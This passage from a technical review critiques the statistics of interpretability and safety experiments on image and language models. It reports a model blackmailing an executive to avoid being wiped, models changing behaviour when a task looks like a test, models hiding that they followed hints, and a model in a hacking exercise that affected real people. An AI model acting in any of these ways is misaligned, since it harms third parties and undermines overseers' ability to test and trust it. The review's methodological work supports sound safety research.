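The first two intervals overlap widely, but the interval for the paired difference between those methods excludes zero. This was the only clear difference in 18 comparisons between the new autoencoder and nine other methods at two distortion levels. Even with no real differences, we would expect about one of the 18 intervals to exclude zero by chance. The new autoencoder also did little better than using no autoencoder, so the experiment gives no good evidence that its features are especially useful for steering.

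### What the averages cover

In a careful paired design, researchers also state which results they treat as independent. *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (2026) tests a network that adjusts the initial noise to suit the prompt. It compares outputs from ordinary random noise with outputs from the adjusted version of the same noise. For each of 100 prompts, it averages the results over five seeds, then analyses the 100 paired differences. The table compares this design with those described above.

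| Experiment | Shared by both arms | Sample | Averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D-Scope, steering | Prompt, initial noise, outline | 1,000 cases, 3 seeds | Over cases, then seeds |
| D-Scope, style removal | Prompt, initial noise | 10 styles, 8 subjects, 5 seeds | Within each style, then over styles |
| Prompt switching | Initial noise, first prompt until the switch | 290 prompt pairs, 4 switch times, 1 noise array per pair | Over all images, with intervals from resampled pairs |
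| Steering at equal distortion | First prompt, initial noise | 296 prompt pairs | Over pairs, with intervals from resampled pairs |
| Adjusted video noise | Prompt, original random noise | 100 prompts, 5 seeds | Over seeds, then prompts |

Treating prompts as the data makes sense for a claim about how an intervention will work on new prompts. The spread between seed averages in D-Scope is more relevant to a claim about new seeds, but three seeds give only a rough estimate of it.

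### Selected example images

Papers about image models rely heavily on example images, which the authors usually select. An intervention that works on 5% of noise arrays will produce about ten convincing pairs in 200 attempts, enough to fill a figure. Every pair would be genuine, but readers could not tell how many attempts had failed.

*Semantic State Reading for Joint Image-Semantic Diffusion Transformers* (2026) handles this well. It shows 60 of 192 pairs of images, one generated with guidance and one without, that share the initial noise and all the noise added later. In these pairs, guidance can change a subject's colour or pose, or the number of objects, while the framing stays the same. The researchers chose the pairs for clear subjects and varied composition, and warn that the selection can't be used to estimate how often each effect occurs. For two of the 12 classes, they also show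 all 16 pairs in the order they were drawn, so readers can judge the frequency.

Choosing examples by a fixed rule also helps, particularly if a paper reports its exceptions. Yeung and colleagues ranked their features by a formula, but for the middle stage they showed the second-ranked feature because the first responded too diffusely across the image. Their late-stage example responds to necklaces on display busts. Of eight candidates, it was the only one for which the six images it responded to most strongly all showed the same kind of object, so most late features are probably harder to interpret.

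Failures can also reveal problems with the measurements. Xu and colleagues show images in which brushwork or mosaic patterns are still visible although the classifier no longer detects the style. The removal rate of 53.8% may therefore overstate how often people would say the style was gone.

### Interventions that change the whole image

A strong enough intervention gives the second image a different layout. The intervention still caused every difference between the two images, but many of those differences are side effects of the new layout and provide little evidence of what the component does.

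In one D-Scope example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the outline without improving the match to the request. Timing also matters. When Yeung and colleagues switched prompts at step 9, the most affected tenth of images had an LPIPS difference of at least 0.63 in the edited area, compared with at least 0.04 when they switched at step 39.

The wrong-feature control is especially useful for strong interventions. With one of the dictionaries for SANA-Sprint, altering the right feature made the style unrecognisable in 89.0% of images, among the highest rates in the study. But altering the wrong feature made it unrecognisable in 49.5%, and the classifier's accuracy on the other nine styles fell to 52.6%. Much of the apparent removal was general damage to the images, and a figure with only the original and the successful edit would not show this.

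A researcher can check whether a pair still corresponds by measuring how much two images from the same prompt and unrelated seeds usually differ. If the edited image differs from the original by that much, the shared noise no longer helps to isolate the effect. Comparing how often the concept appears in images generated with and without the edit is then better.

Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, use such frequencies to study when a feature forms. They stop a run partway, complete it many times with fresh noise and measure the share of completed images that contain the feature. For one picture of a horse, this share rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500, counting down to the finished image at step 0. They also judge the influence of training images by how removing them changes the distribution of completed images. The method needs a sampler that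 adds noise during generation, since DDIM would complete the run identically every time.

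## Resampling a language model's reasoning to measure causal influence

For images, Georgiev and colleagues stopped a run partway and completed it many times with fresh noise. The same method works for text. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model writes that its survival comes first and then tries to blackmail someone. The sentence may have led to the blackmail, or the model may have tried it anyway. To find out, a researcher can keep the reasoning before that sentence, regenerate the rest many times with the sentence and many times without it, and compare how often the model attempts blackmail.

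### Comparing two sets of continuations

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence in three steps:

1. Keep the text before the sentence and generate 100 continuations. In each one, the model writes a new sentence in that place and carries on to an answer.
2. Keep the text up to and including the original sentence and generate 100 continuations from there.
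3. Drop the continuations from step 1 whose new sentence means much the same as the original, and compare the remaining answers with those from step 2.

To measure how similar two sentences are in meaning, a second model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The two sentences count as different if they are less similar than the median pair in the dataset.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the share of continuations that give a particular answer without the sentence, and p is the share with it, then

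importance = sum over all answers of q × ln(q / p)

Bogdan and colleagues call this measure counterfactual importance. However, both sets of samples use fresh noise, so it measures a shift between output distributions rather than what a particular trace would have become.

Suppose 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail with the sentence and 45 of 100 without it. The importance is

0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.60) + 0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.40) = −0.129 + 0.175 = 0.046

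The divergence is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and positive otherwise, so it gives the size of a shift but not its direction. It also has a positive bias. Two sets of 100 from the same distribution will seldom match exactly, and every mismatch raises the score. For small differences, the divergence is about half the sum of (q − p)² / p. If the sentence does nothing, (q − p)² averages 2p(1 − p) / n, where n is the number of continuations in each arm. Substituting this gives an expected score of

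(number of possible outcomes − 1) / n

With 100 continuations per arm, a sentence with no effect on the outcome scores 0.01 on average if there are two possible outcomes and 0.05 if there are six. In the two-outcome example, such a sentence would score 0.046 or higher only about 3% of the time. With six outcomes, 0.046 would be slightly below its average score.

This bias raises every score, so averaging over many sentences does not remove it. The filter in step 3 can make it worse. If only 20 of the 100 new sentences differ enough from the original, the expected score of a sentence with no effect rises from 0.01 to 0.03 when there are two possible outcomes. Sentences that the model tends to write again will therefore look more important than they are. To measure the bias, a researcher can generate a second set of continuations with the original sentence, reduce that set to the size of the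 filtered set, and calculate its divergence from the first set generated with the original sentence.

### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence would require over 14,000 continuations for an average trace. Sampling from every token would require about 29 times as many. Bogdan and Macar add that sentences, unlike tokens, can be sorted into categories and compared.

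Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on the answer than those that recalled facts or did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 needs only three bits. In the thirteenth sentence, it started to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

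An older method interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and forces an immediate answer. It missed the importance of the thirteenth sentence because the model had by then chosen a better approach but had not yet done the calculation. Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that resampling can still underrate a sentence if the model would reach the same idea another way.

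### Reasons for blackmail

The reason a model misbehaves can matter as much as what it does, because a scheming model and a confused one need very different fixes (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, *Why Did My Model Do That?*). In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to study a model's motives in a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues (2025). The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at 5pm, that only the chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair.

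Macar and colleagues tested two Qwen models, a Llama-Nemotron model and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. One language model sorted the replies into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled the sentences by function, such as self-preservation, finding leverage or planning.

On the basic measure, all the kinds of sentence had similar importance. Macar and colleagues attribute this to models restating a deleted idea later on. They therefore measured resilience, the number of times an idea comes back:

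1. Regenerate the text from the sentence onwards.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, add one to the score and repeat from that new sentence. If not, stop.

They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, about one to four rounds, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

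If about half of the continuations end in blackmail, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. That divergence is less than the 0.01 that chance alone would produce with two outcomes and 100 continuations per arm. It may be this low because the calculation pooled or smoothed the counts, or because nearly all the continuations ended the same way. In the second case, the low score could mean the decision was already settled before the sentence appeared.

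Resilience has a separate problem if its similarity threshold is the median over all pairs of sentences, as in *Thought Anchors*. An unrelated sentence would have an even chance of counting as similar, and at least one of ten independent unrelated sentences would do so 99.9% of the time. The resilience score would therefore partly depend on how much text was left to search. Comparing the scores of sentences at similar positions in the reasoning would reduce this effect.

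### Filtering by what comes later

The filter in *Thought Anchors* uses only the sentence that replaces the original. This causes no selection bias, because the later text depends only on the text so far and on fresh noise. The text that follows a given sentence therefore has the same distribution whether the model wrote that sentence or a researcher inserted it.

The stricter filter in *Thought Branches* looks at all the later text, which also depends on where the reasoning is heading. Suppose that deleting a planning sentence makes no difference, and 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail either way. A model that goes on to blackmail someone will usually restate the plan, and a model that does something else usually won't:

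| | Plan restated | Plan absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ends in blackmail | 54 | 6 |
| Ends another way | 4 | 36 |

Only 6 of the 42 continuations without the plan (14%) end in blackmail. The filter makes the blackmail rate seem to fall from 60% to 14%, which gives the sentence an importance of 0.45. The filter would raise the score of a self-preservation sentence much less if models wrote such sentences about equally often whatever they went on to do. The higher score for planning might therefore appear even if neither kind of sentence had any effect.

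A cleaner design would redraw a sentence whenever it restates the idea, keep everything before it, and continue from there. A trace heading for blackmail would then stay in the sample but have to continue without stating the plan. The repeated resampling in *Thought Branches* partly does this, but it returns to the closest match instead of the first, and the final measure still selects whole continuations.

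### Traces chosen for their ending

Macar and colleagues also chose only original traces that ended in blackmail. This does not bias the comparison for any one trace, since both arms start from the same text and get fresh continuations. But it limits the claim to reasoning that led to blackmail. Perhaps early thoughts of survival often affect whether a model resorts to blackmail when either outcome is still likely. A sample that excludes traces without blackmail would be poorly suited to detecting this effect.

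Even 2,000 continuations from one opening are evidence only about that opening, so a claim about how a model behaves in the scenario rests on 20 selected traces, however many continuations each opening gets. A random sample of traces, including those that end in acceptance, would support a broader claim.

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* comes closer to this. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using eight prompts on which its answers varied. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, regardless of its decision, and resampled once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the probability of "yes". Because these changes can be positive or negative, chance errors in them tend to cancel out, unlike chance errors in a divergence.

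A sentence saying that the question was whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of "yes" for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that it served as a reminder that the standard for an interview is lower than for a job. The effect of "Okay, let's see" ranged from −1.6 to +2.0 points on the three résumés where it was among the largest effects. Since that phrase should hardly matter, many of the other effects of one or two points may be noise.

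The same experiment shows why correlation is a poor measure of influence. Nearly every trace containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no", but the sentence had almost no effect on the answer because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

### A motive that leaves no words

Macar and colleagues call their self-preservation result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive. The prompt tells Alex about the wipe, which could influence the model even if it writes nothing about survival.

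In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams found a clear case of behaviour that persisted after the related words were removed from the reasoning. They trained coding models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program uses) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until they detected no mention of being tested. The gap in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary tasks was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. The blackmail experiment is therefore good evidence that individual self-preservation sentences matter little in these traces, but much weaker evidence that self-preservation itself matters little.

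No replication of the blackmail analysis seems to have been published. The four models in *Thought Branches* are also dated. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for similar misbehaviour in at least 14 newer models.

### Sentences from the model and sentences from outside

A researcher can also insert a sentence instead of removing one. An insertion is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To get on-policy sentences, Macar and colleagues sampled many possible next sentences and kept those that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. They wrote off-policy sentences by hand, or took them from other models or from the same model in a different context.

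Off-policy insertions had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while on-policy insertions had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The results were similar at randomly chosen positions. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that the model ignores or overwrites unfamiliar text because such text triggers error correction.

The immediate reactions fit this explanation only partly. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored 11% of on-policy sentences and 25% to 28% of the others. But they changed their plans about equally often, after 67% of on-policy sentences and 62% to 65% of the others. In maths problems, by contrast, the model ignored 32% of on-policy sentences and only 9% of handwritten ones.

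The on-policy sentences may also have suited their context better. "However, that's speculative" challenges the idea just before it, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. Also, the model can produce on-policy doubt only at positions where it has some chance of expressing doubt. If positions without such a sentence were excluded only from the on-policy results, the comparison would favour on-policy insertion.

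*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that an edit can change how a model uses its reasoning. Kang and colleagues had a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model add three-digit numbers in steps and altered a digit in one of the steps. For the second addition, the model's next result followed the altered digit in only 21.1% of cases. They then forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited runs. (Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token.) The result now followed the altered digit in 73.3% of cases, compared with 14.7% when the attention patterns came from other edited runs, so the forcing itself does not explain the rise.

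An experimenter who only edited the text would have concluded that the model hardly used the step, although the model probably does use it when nobody interferes. The test covers only simple sums, where the model may know the answer without reasoning. The researchers also wrote the original reasoning to a fixed template, so even the unedited text was not quite the model's own.

Other work from 2026 finds large effects from text that the model did not write:

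- *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave two versions of a model complete reasoning from a third version, on ten problems where that reasoning was wrong and both receivers were right on their own. One receiver copied the wrong answer on all ten problems and the other on seven.
- *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and compared 100 replies per query with and without each hint. The hints influenced the replies.

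A complete argument with an answer, or a direct hint, gives a model more to act on than a vague expression of doubt. The weak effects in *Thought Branches* may therefore depend as much on the content of the sentences as on their source.

The style of the reasoning also affects accuracy. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine models and generated eight continuations from each edited text. The models usually recovered from false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia, often after writing something like "Wait". Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models then expressed doubt in 8% of sentences, compared with 15% in normal reasoning.

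The tests used only problems that every model had already solved, so recovery is probably less reliable on harder problems. The paraphrase result also casts doubt on the similarity filters' assumption that sentences with the same meaning have the same effect.

### Reasoning transplanted from a hinted prompt

Models sometimes follow a hint without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues studied this with multiple-choice questions and hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations, and did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

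The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied text got longer. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions in the reasoning, and that the effect accumulates.

The experiment supports the claim that the copied text can lead to the hinted answer without the hint. But the rate of that answer rises because the experiment uses traces that end in it. Suppose the model answers B 30% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. Copying any trace that ends in B, whether or not the model saw the hint, would raise the rate from 30% to nearly 100% by the last sentence, and most of that rise has nothing to do with the hint.

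Transplanting a random sample of hinted traces would isolate the effect. If the text carried all of the hint's influence, the average rate of B would rise from 30% to 50%. Random traces from the prompt without the hint would not raise the average, because the current chance of B is already the average over everything the model might write next. Another finding relies less on the selected traces, since it covers all the reasoning that Macar and colleagues collected. The word "Wait" was 30% less common with a hint, which fits the idea that hints discourage the model from reconsidering.

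### Whether one trace is enough

Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is "fundamentally inadequate" for interpreting a reasoning model. This is right for claims about what usually drives a model's behaviour, because one trace cannot show how often the model would reach the same decision without a given sentence.

It is too strong for claims about the trace itself. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, defend local causal claims about how much an earlier sentence raised the probability of a later sentence the model actually wrote. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence at a time and recalculates the probability of every later sentence as written. It then fits a linear model to these changes to score each pair of sentences. It generates no new text, so there is no sampling noise, and the number of runs grows only in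 proportion to the number of sentences.

AttriCoT's scores predicted the model's behaviour on maths problems up to 15–30% better, depending on the model, than a method from *Thought Anchors* that hides sentences. This comparison did not include resampling. Deleting a sentence also leaves text that the model might never have written, so it has the same problems as other off-policy edits.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise scores a fixed answer to avoid sampling noise. This works well when the answer comes next, because the model's probability for it is then exact. If more reasoning comes first, the answer's probability depends on all the ways that reasoning could go, and resampling is the practical way to estimate that probability.

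Some measures mix the two kinds of claim. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupts one step of a successful trace and regenerates the rest several times. It calls the resulting score a probability of necessity and sufficiency, a term for counterfactuals about individual cases. But the continuations use fresh noise, so the score mainly measures how often the model fails after the corruption, not whether the original run would have failed.

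### Where shared noise could help

These resampling experiments can estimate an average effect without shared noise, but using the same draws in both arms could make the estimate more precise and reduce the bias of the divergence. With two outcomes and a correlation of ρ between the arms, the expected divergence for a sentence with no effect falls from 1/n to (1 − ρ)/n. With 100 continuations and a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 0.01 to 0.002.

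The replacement sentence will often differ in length from the original, which would shift all the later draws. The researcher can avoid this by restarting the stream of draws after the sentence in both arms. The texts will still usually diverge long before the end of a trace, since the traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged more than 4,000 tokens. Shared noise is more promising for a sentence near the end of the reasoning, a small change of wording, or a decision that follows within a few tokens.

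Fixing the noise is least useful for explaining one long trace. A researcher who had recorded the noise could delete a sentence, replay the rest and see whether the blackmail disappeared. This would show what the program would have done on that noise. But once the later random draws determine different choices than they did in the original run, the blackmail may disappear even if the sentence has no effect on how often it happens, as in the earlier example of the discarded random number.

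## Failure rates, rare outputs and safety tests that use too few draws

A replay can explain what a program did on one set of draws, but a deployed model uses fresh draws for every request. A claim that the model is safe is therefore a claim about how often it produces harmful outputs across those draws. Safety tests often estimate this rate from very few draws, and tests of image models commonly use a single seed for each prompt.

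### Removed content that returns on other seeds

Developers sometimes edit an image model to stop it from producing certain content, such as nudity or an artist's style. In September 2026, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested nine ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers took 200 prompts from a benchmark and generated one image for each with the benchmark's own seed. They then tried 20 other seeds per prompt, which gave 4,000 images per method. They used an automated classifier to detect nudity. The last column of the table covers only prompts that had passed on the benchmark seed.

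| Method | Failures, benchmark seed | Failures, 20 other seeds | Failures on other seeds after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| RECELER | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
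| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The study's headline result is that nudity returned in up to 55% of images for prompts that had seemed safe. That was the rate for FMN, which had already failed on 76% of prompts with the benchmark seed, so its benchmark result was already reason not to trust it. The rates for the other eight methods ranged from 1% to 31%.

For every method, the failure rate on the benchmark seed was within about five percentage points of the rate across the 20 other seeds. But with ESD, prompts that had passed on the benchmark seed still produced nudity on 7% of the other seeds, and the totals imply about 48% for prompts that had failed. One image is therefore some evidence about a prompt, but a prompt that passes may still fail for many users.

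Using one seed per prompt is sensible if the goal is an average across prompts. For a fixed number of images, one image from each of many prompts gives a more precise average than many images from each of a few. But one image is too few to judge how the model behaves on any particular prompt.

Safety tests commonly use one fixed seed per prompt. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a removal method on 4,703 prompts, using the seed that the dataset supplies for each one. They did this for reproducibility and fairness, and giving every method the same noise does make a comparison fairer if the hardware also matches. However, they also compared settings for their method on this dataset, which can fit the method to the benchmark's noise. A final test on new seeds would show whether this had happened.

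The choice of seed can also change how models rank. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, ran four image models on 1,000 prompts with three seeds. The order of the models depended on the seed for two of three automatic measures of how well the images matched the prompts. Zhang and Wan blame the measures, but the models that swapped places had almost equal scores, and even a perfect measure would sometimes reverse the order of models that close. On one measure, for example, one model led by 0.02 on one seed and the other led by 0.01 on another.

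### How many seeds it takes to find a failure

If content returns on a fraction p of noise arrays, the probability that k independent seeds all miss it is

(1 − p)^k

Content that returns on 20% of noise arrays escapes one seed 80% of the time and ten seeds about 11% of the time. Rarer failures need far more seeds:

| Failure rate | Missed by 1 seed | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 | Missed by 300 |
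| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 1% | almost never |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 36% | almost never |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 74% |

Even the 20-seed test in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* would therefore usually miss a prompt that fails 1% of the time. It estimates the average over 200 prompts much better, because that estimate uses 4,000 images.

### Training on the noise that still fails

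The same study proposes a remedy called Adaptive Noise Sampling. Many removal methods repeatedly generate images from random noise and adjust the model to make the unwanted content less likely. As training continues, fewer noise arrays produce the content, and adjustments based on the others achieve little. Adaptive Noise Sampling generates images from 20 noise arrays at a time. A classifier scores each image for the unwanted content, and the program trains on only the four highest-scoring images, giving more weight to higher scores.

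With this added to four of the methods, the failure rate across the 20 seeds fell from 12.3% to 1.5% for ACE, from 12.8% to 5.0% for ESD, from 17.3% to 8.2% for RECELER and from 28.6% to 16.0% for EAP. For prompts that had passed on the benchmark seed, the range of failure rates fell from 4–25% to 0.5–10%. The first set of figures is the better comparison, because the prompts that pass on the benchmark seed are different before and after the change.

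The evidence for the improvement is fairly strong. The classifier that measured failures was not the one that guided training, and people who judged 2,000 images per method broadly agreed with its results. General image quality, by a standard measure, got worse for ACE and EAP and better for the other two methods. The researchers do not claim to have removed nudity for every noise array, and they acknowledge that training and testing may both have missed very rare failures. If only one array in 1,000 still produces nudity, 98% of batches of 20 arrays will contain no example to train on.

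### Refusals that change between runs

Language models raise the same problem. Larsen repeated the refusal test at four temperatures and collected 20 responses per prompt from each model. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts drew more than one kind of response. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses fell into the same category. By this standard, 89% of the copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

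A model that always complies with harmful requests is perfectly consistent but unsafe. In Larsen's tests, responses varied most at temperature 1, but full compliance was also rarest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. His advice to use low temperatures where safety matters does not follow from the fact that responses are more consistent there.

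Larsen also recommends at least three responses per prompt. In one model, the most common category among three responses matched the most common among all 20 for 95% of prompts. Matching the most common category is a poor target for a safety test. Suppose a model complies with a request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses. Most of the three responses will be refusals 97% of the time, which counts as a match, but the three will include a compliant response only 27% of the time.

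An attacker can repeat a request until it succeeds, and a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Larsen estimated that an attacker would typically need two tries, but this estimate covers only the 454 combinations of prompt and model that had produced at least one compliant response. The other 87% of combinations had produced none in 20 responses. This is weak evidence of safety, because a prompt with a 14% compliance rate would produce none in 20 independent responses about 5% of the time.

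Much more capable models also vary between runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If every run had the same 9-in-43 chance of this, a test with one run would have missed the behaviour 79% of the time, and a test with five runs would have missed it 31% of the time. Even with 43 runs, the 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about 11% to 35%.

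### Variation between prompts and between draws

A failure rate measured on a set of prompts can be wrong because the test happened to include unusually easy or hard prompts, or because the draws were lucky or unlucky. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error. If a tester takes n prompts at random and runs each one K times, the variance of the estimated rate is

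(variance between prompts + variance between draws / K) / n

The first term is the variance of the prompts' true failure rates. The second is the average variance of a single result when the prompt stays the same. If the failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs reduce the variance of the estimate by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so the tester needs more prompts to reduce it further.

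The formula also shows when repeated draws matter. A claim about a fixed list of prompts involves only the variation between draws, but extending it to the prompts that future users will write adds the variation between prompts.

Pairing two models by prompt removes some of the variation between prompts from the comparison. Miller's formula for this pairing assumes that the draws are independent. Pairing by noise as well gives both models the same draws on each prompt, which can remove some of the remaining variation.

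This table continues the example and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' failure rates across prompts. Where the models share noise, it also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their random errors. Each entry is the variance for one prompt, which the tester divides by the number of prompts.

| Design | From prompts | From draws | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts, separate noise | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
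| Same prompts, separate noise | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Same prompts, shared noise | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Same prompts, ten separate draws per arm | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| Same prompts, ten shared draws per arm | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.100 |

Ten separate draws per arm give a lower-variance estimate here than one shared draw, but they take ten times as much compute. Once each arm has ten draws, sharing them between arms reduces the variance only slightly, because most of what remains comes from the prompts.

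(Miller works through a similar example without any variation between draws and says that pairing by prompt reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. By Miller's own formula, it falls by half, to 1/12. The number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference in that example is therefore about 727, not 969.)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives more realistic figures for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The paper calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model. This is too strong for closely related models, such as a model and its compressed copy,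 which can share noise usefully. All the paper's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so pairing and averaging could help by different amounts when measuring refusals, since a model may refuse most harmful prompts every time.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation between draws. In the example with evenly spread failure rates, greedy decoding would turn every rate below one half into 0 and every rate above it into 1. The variance between draws would fall from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between prompts would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for one run per prompt would stay at 1/4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found a similar shift on a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from the draws at temperature 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

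### Testing for any shift in the replies

Sometimes a team does not know which change to look for. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a general test of whether two arms have the same output distribution:

1. Generate the same number of replies from each arm, with independent noise.
2. Use a second model to measure how similar in meaning the replies are, both for pairs within the original arm and for pairs with one reply from each arm.
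3. Calculate how much these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle the replies between the arms at random, repeat the calculation, and do this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling the labels accounts for the ordinary variation between replies. If the edit has no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" are arbitrary, so the observed difference should look like any of the shuffled ones. This requires the replies to be independent, so the two groups should not share noise.

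In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. None of the four medical roles caused a significant shift for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the four unrelated roles, two caused a significant shift for GPT-4 (a comedian and a reviewer for an AI conference) and three did for GPT-3.5. Most of the smaller models showed no such pattern. The size of the difference means little without the p-value. For GPT-4, "doctor" scored 0.22, which was not significant, and "child" scored 0.27, which was, so a score of about 0.2 may reflect only ordinary variation.

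As Rauba and colleagues point out, a result that is not significant does not show that the two distributions are the same. The test is especially likely to miss rare harm. Suppose an edit makes 1% of replies dangerous and leaves the rest unchanged. A sample of 20 replies from the edited model would contain no dangerous reply 82% of the time, and a single one would barely affect the similarities. A team that knows which harm it is worried about should directly count the replies that contain it.

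### When a test finds no failures

If a team runs a model 300 times and sees no failures, the result is good evidence against failure rates above 1%, but it does not rule out lower rates. A true rate of 1% would make the result surprising, because the probability of no failures in 300 runs would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading here because it gives zero when the observed rate p is zero, as if the team had proved that the model never fails.

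For n runs without a failure, the upper 95% limit solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. At a rate just under 1%, a service that handles a million similar requests a day could produce almost 10,000 failures in that time.

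Some failures are too rare for ordinary test suites to detect reliably. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored from its 5.1 models contained certain unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task. At that rate, a test with 300 runs would have at most a 3% chance of including even one such action.

The limit also applies only to the kind of request that the team tested. If the team runs one prompt 300 times without a failure, it learns that this prompt fails less than about 1% of the time. If it runs 300 randomly chosen prompts once each with no failures, it learns that the average failure rate is below about 1%, but some prompts may still fail every time. If one prompt in 200 always fails, a random sample of 300 will miss all such prompts 22% of the time. Attackers do not choose prompts at random, so neither test puts a limit on how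 often they will succeed.

### Telling two small rates apart

Comparing two small failure rates can take even more runs. With independent draws, the number needed in each arm is approximately

7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

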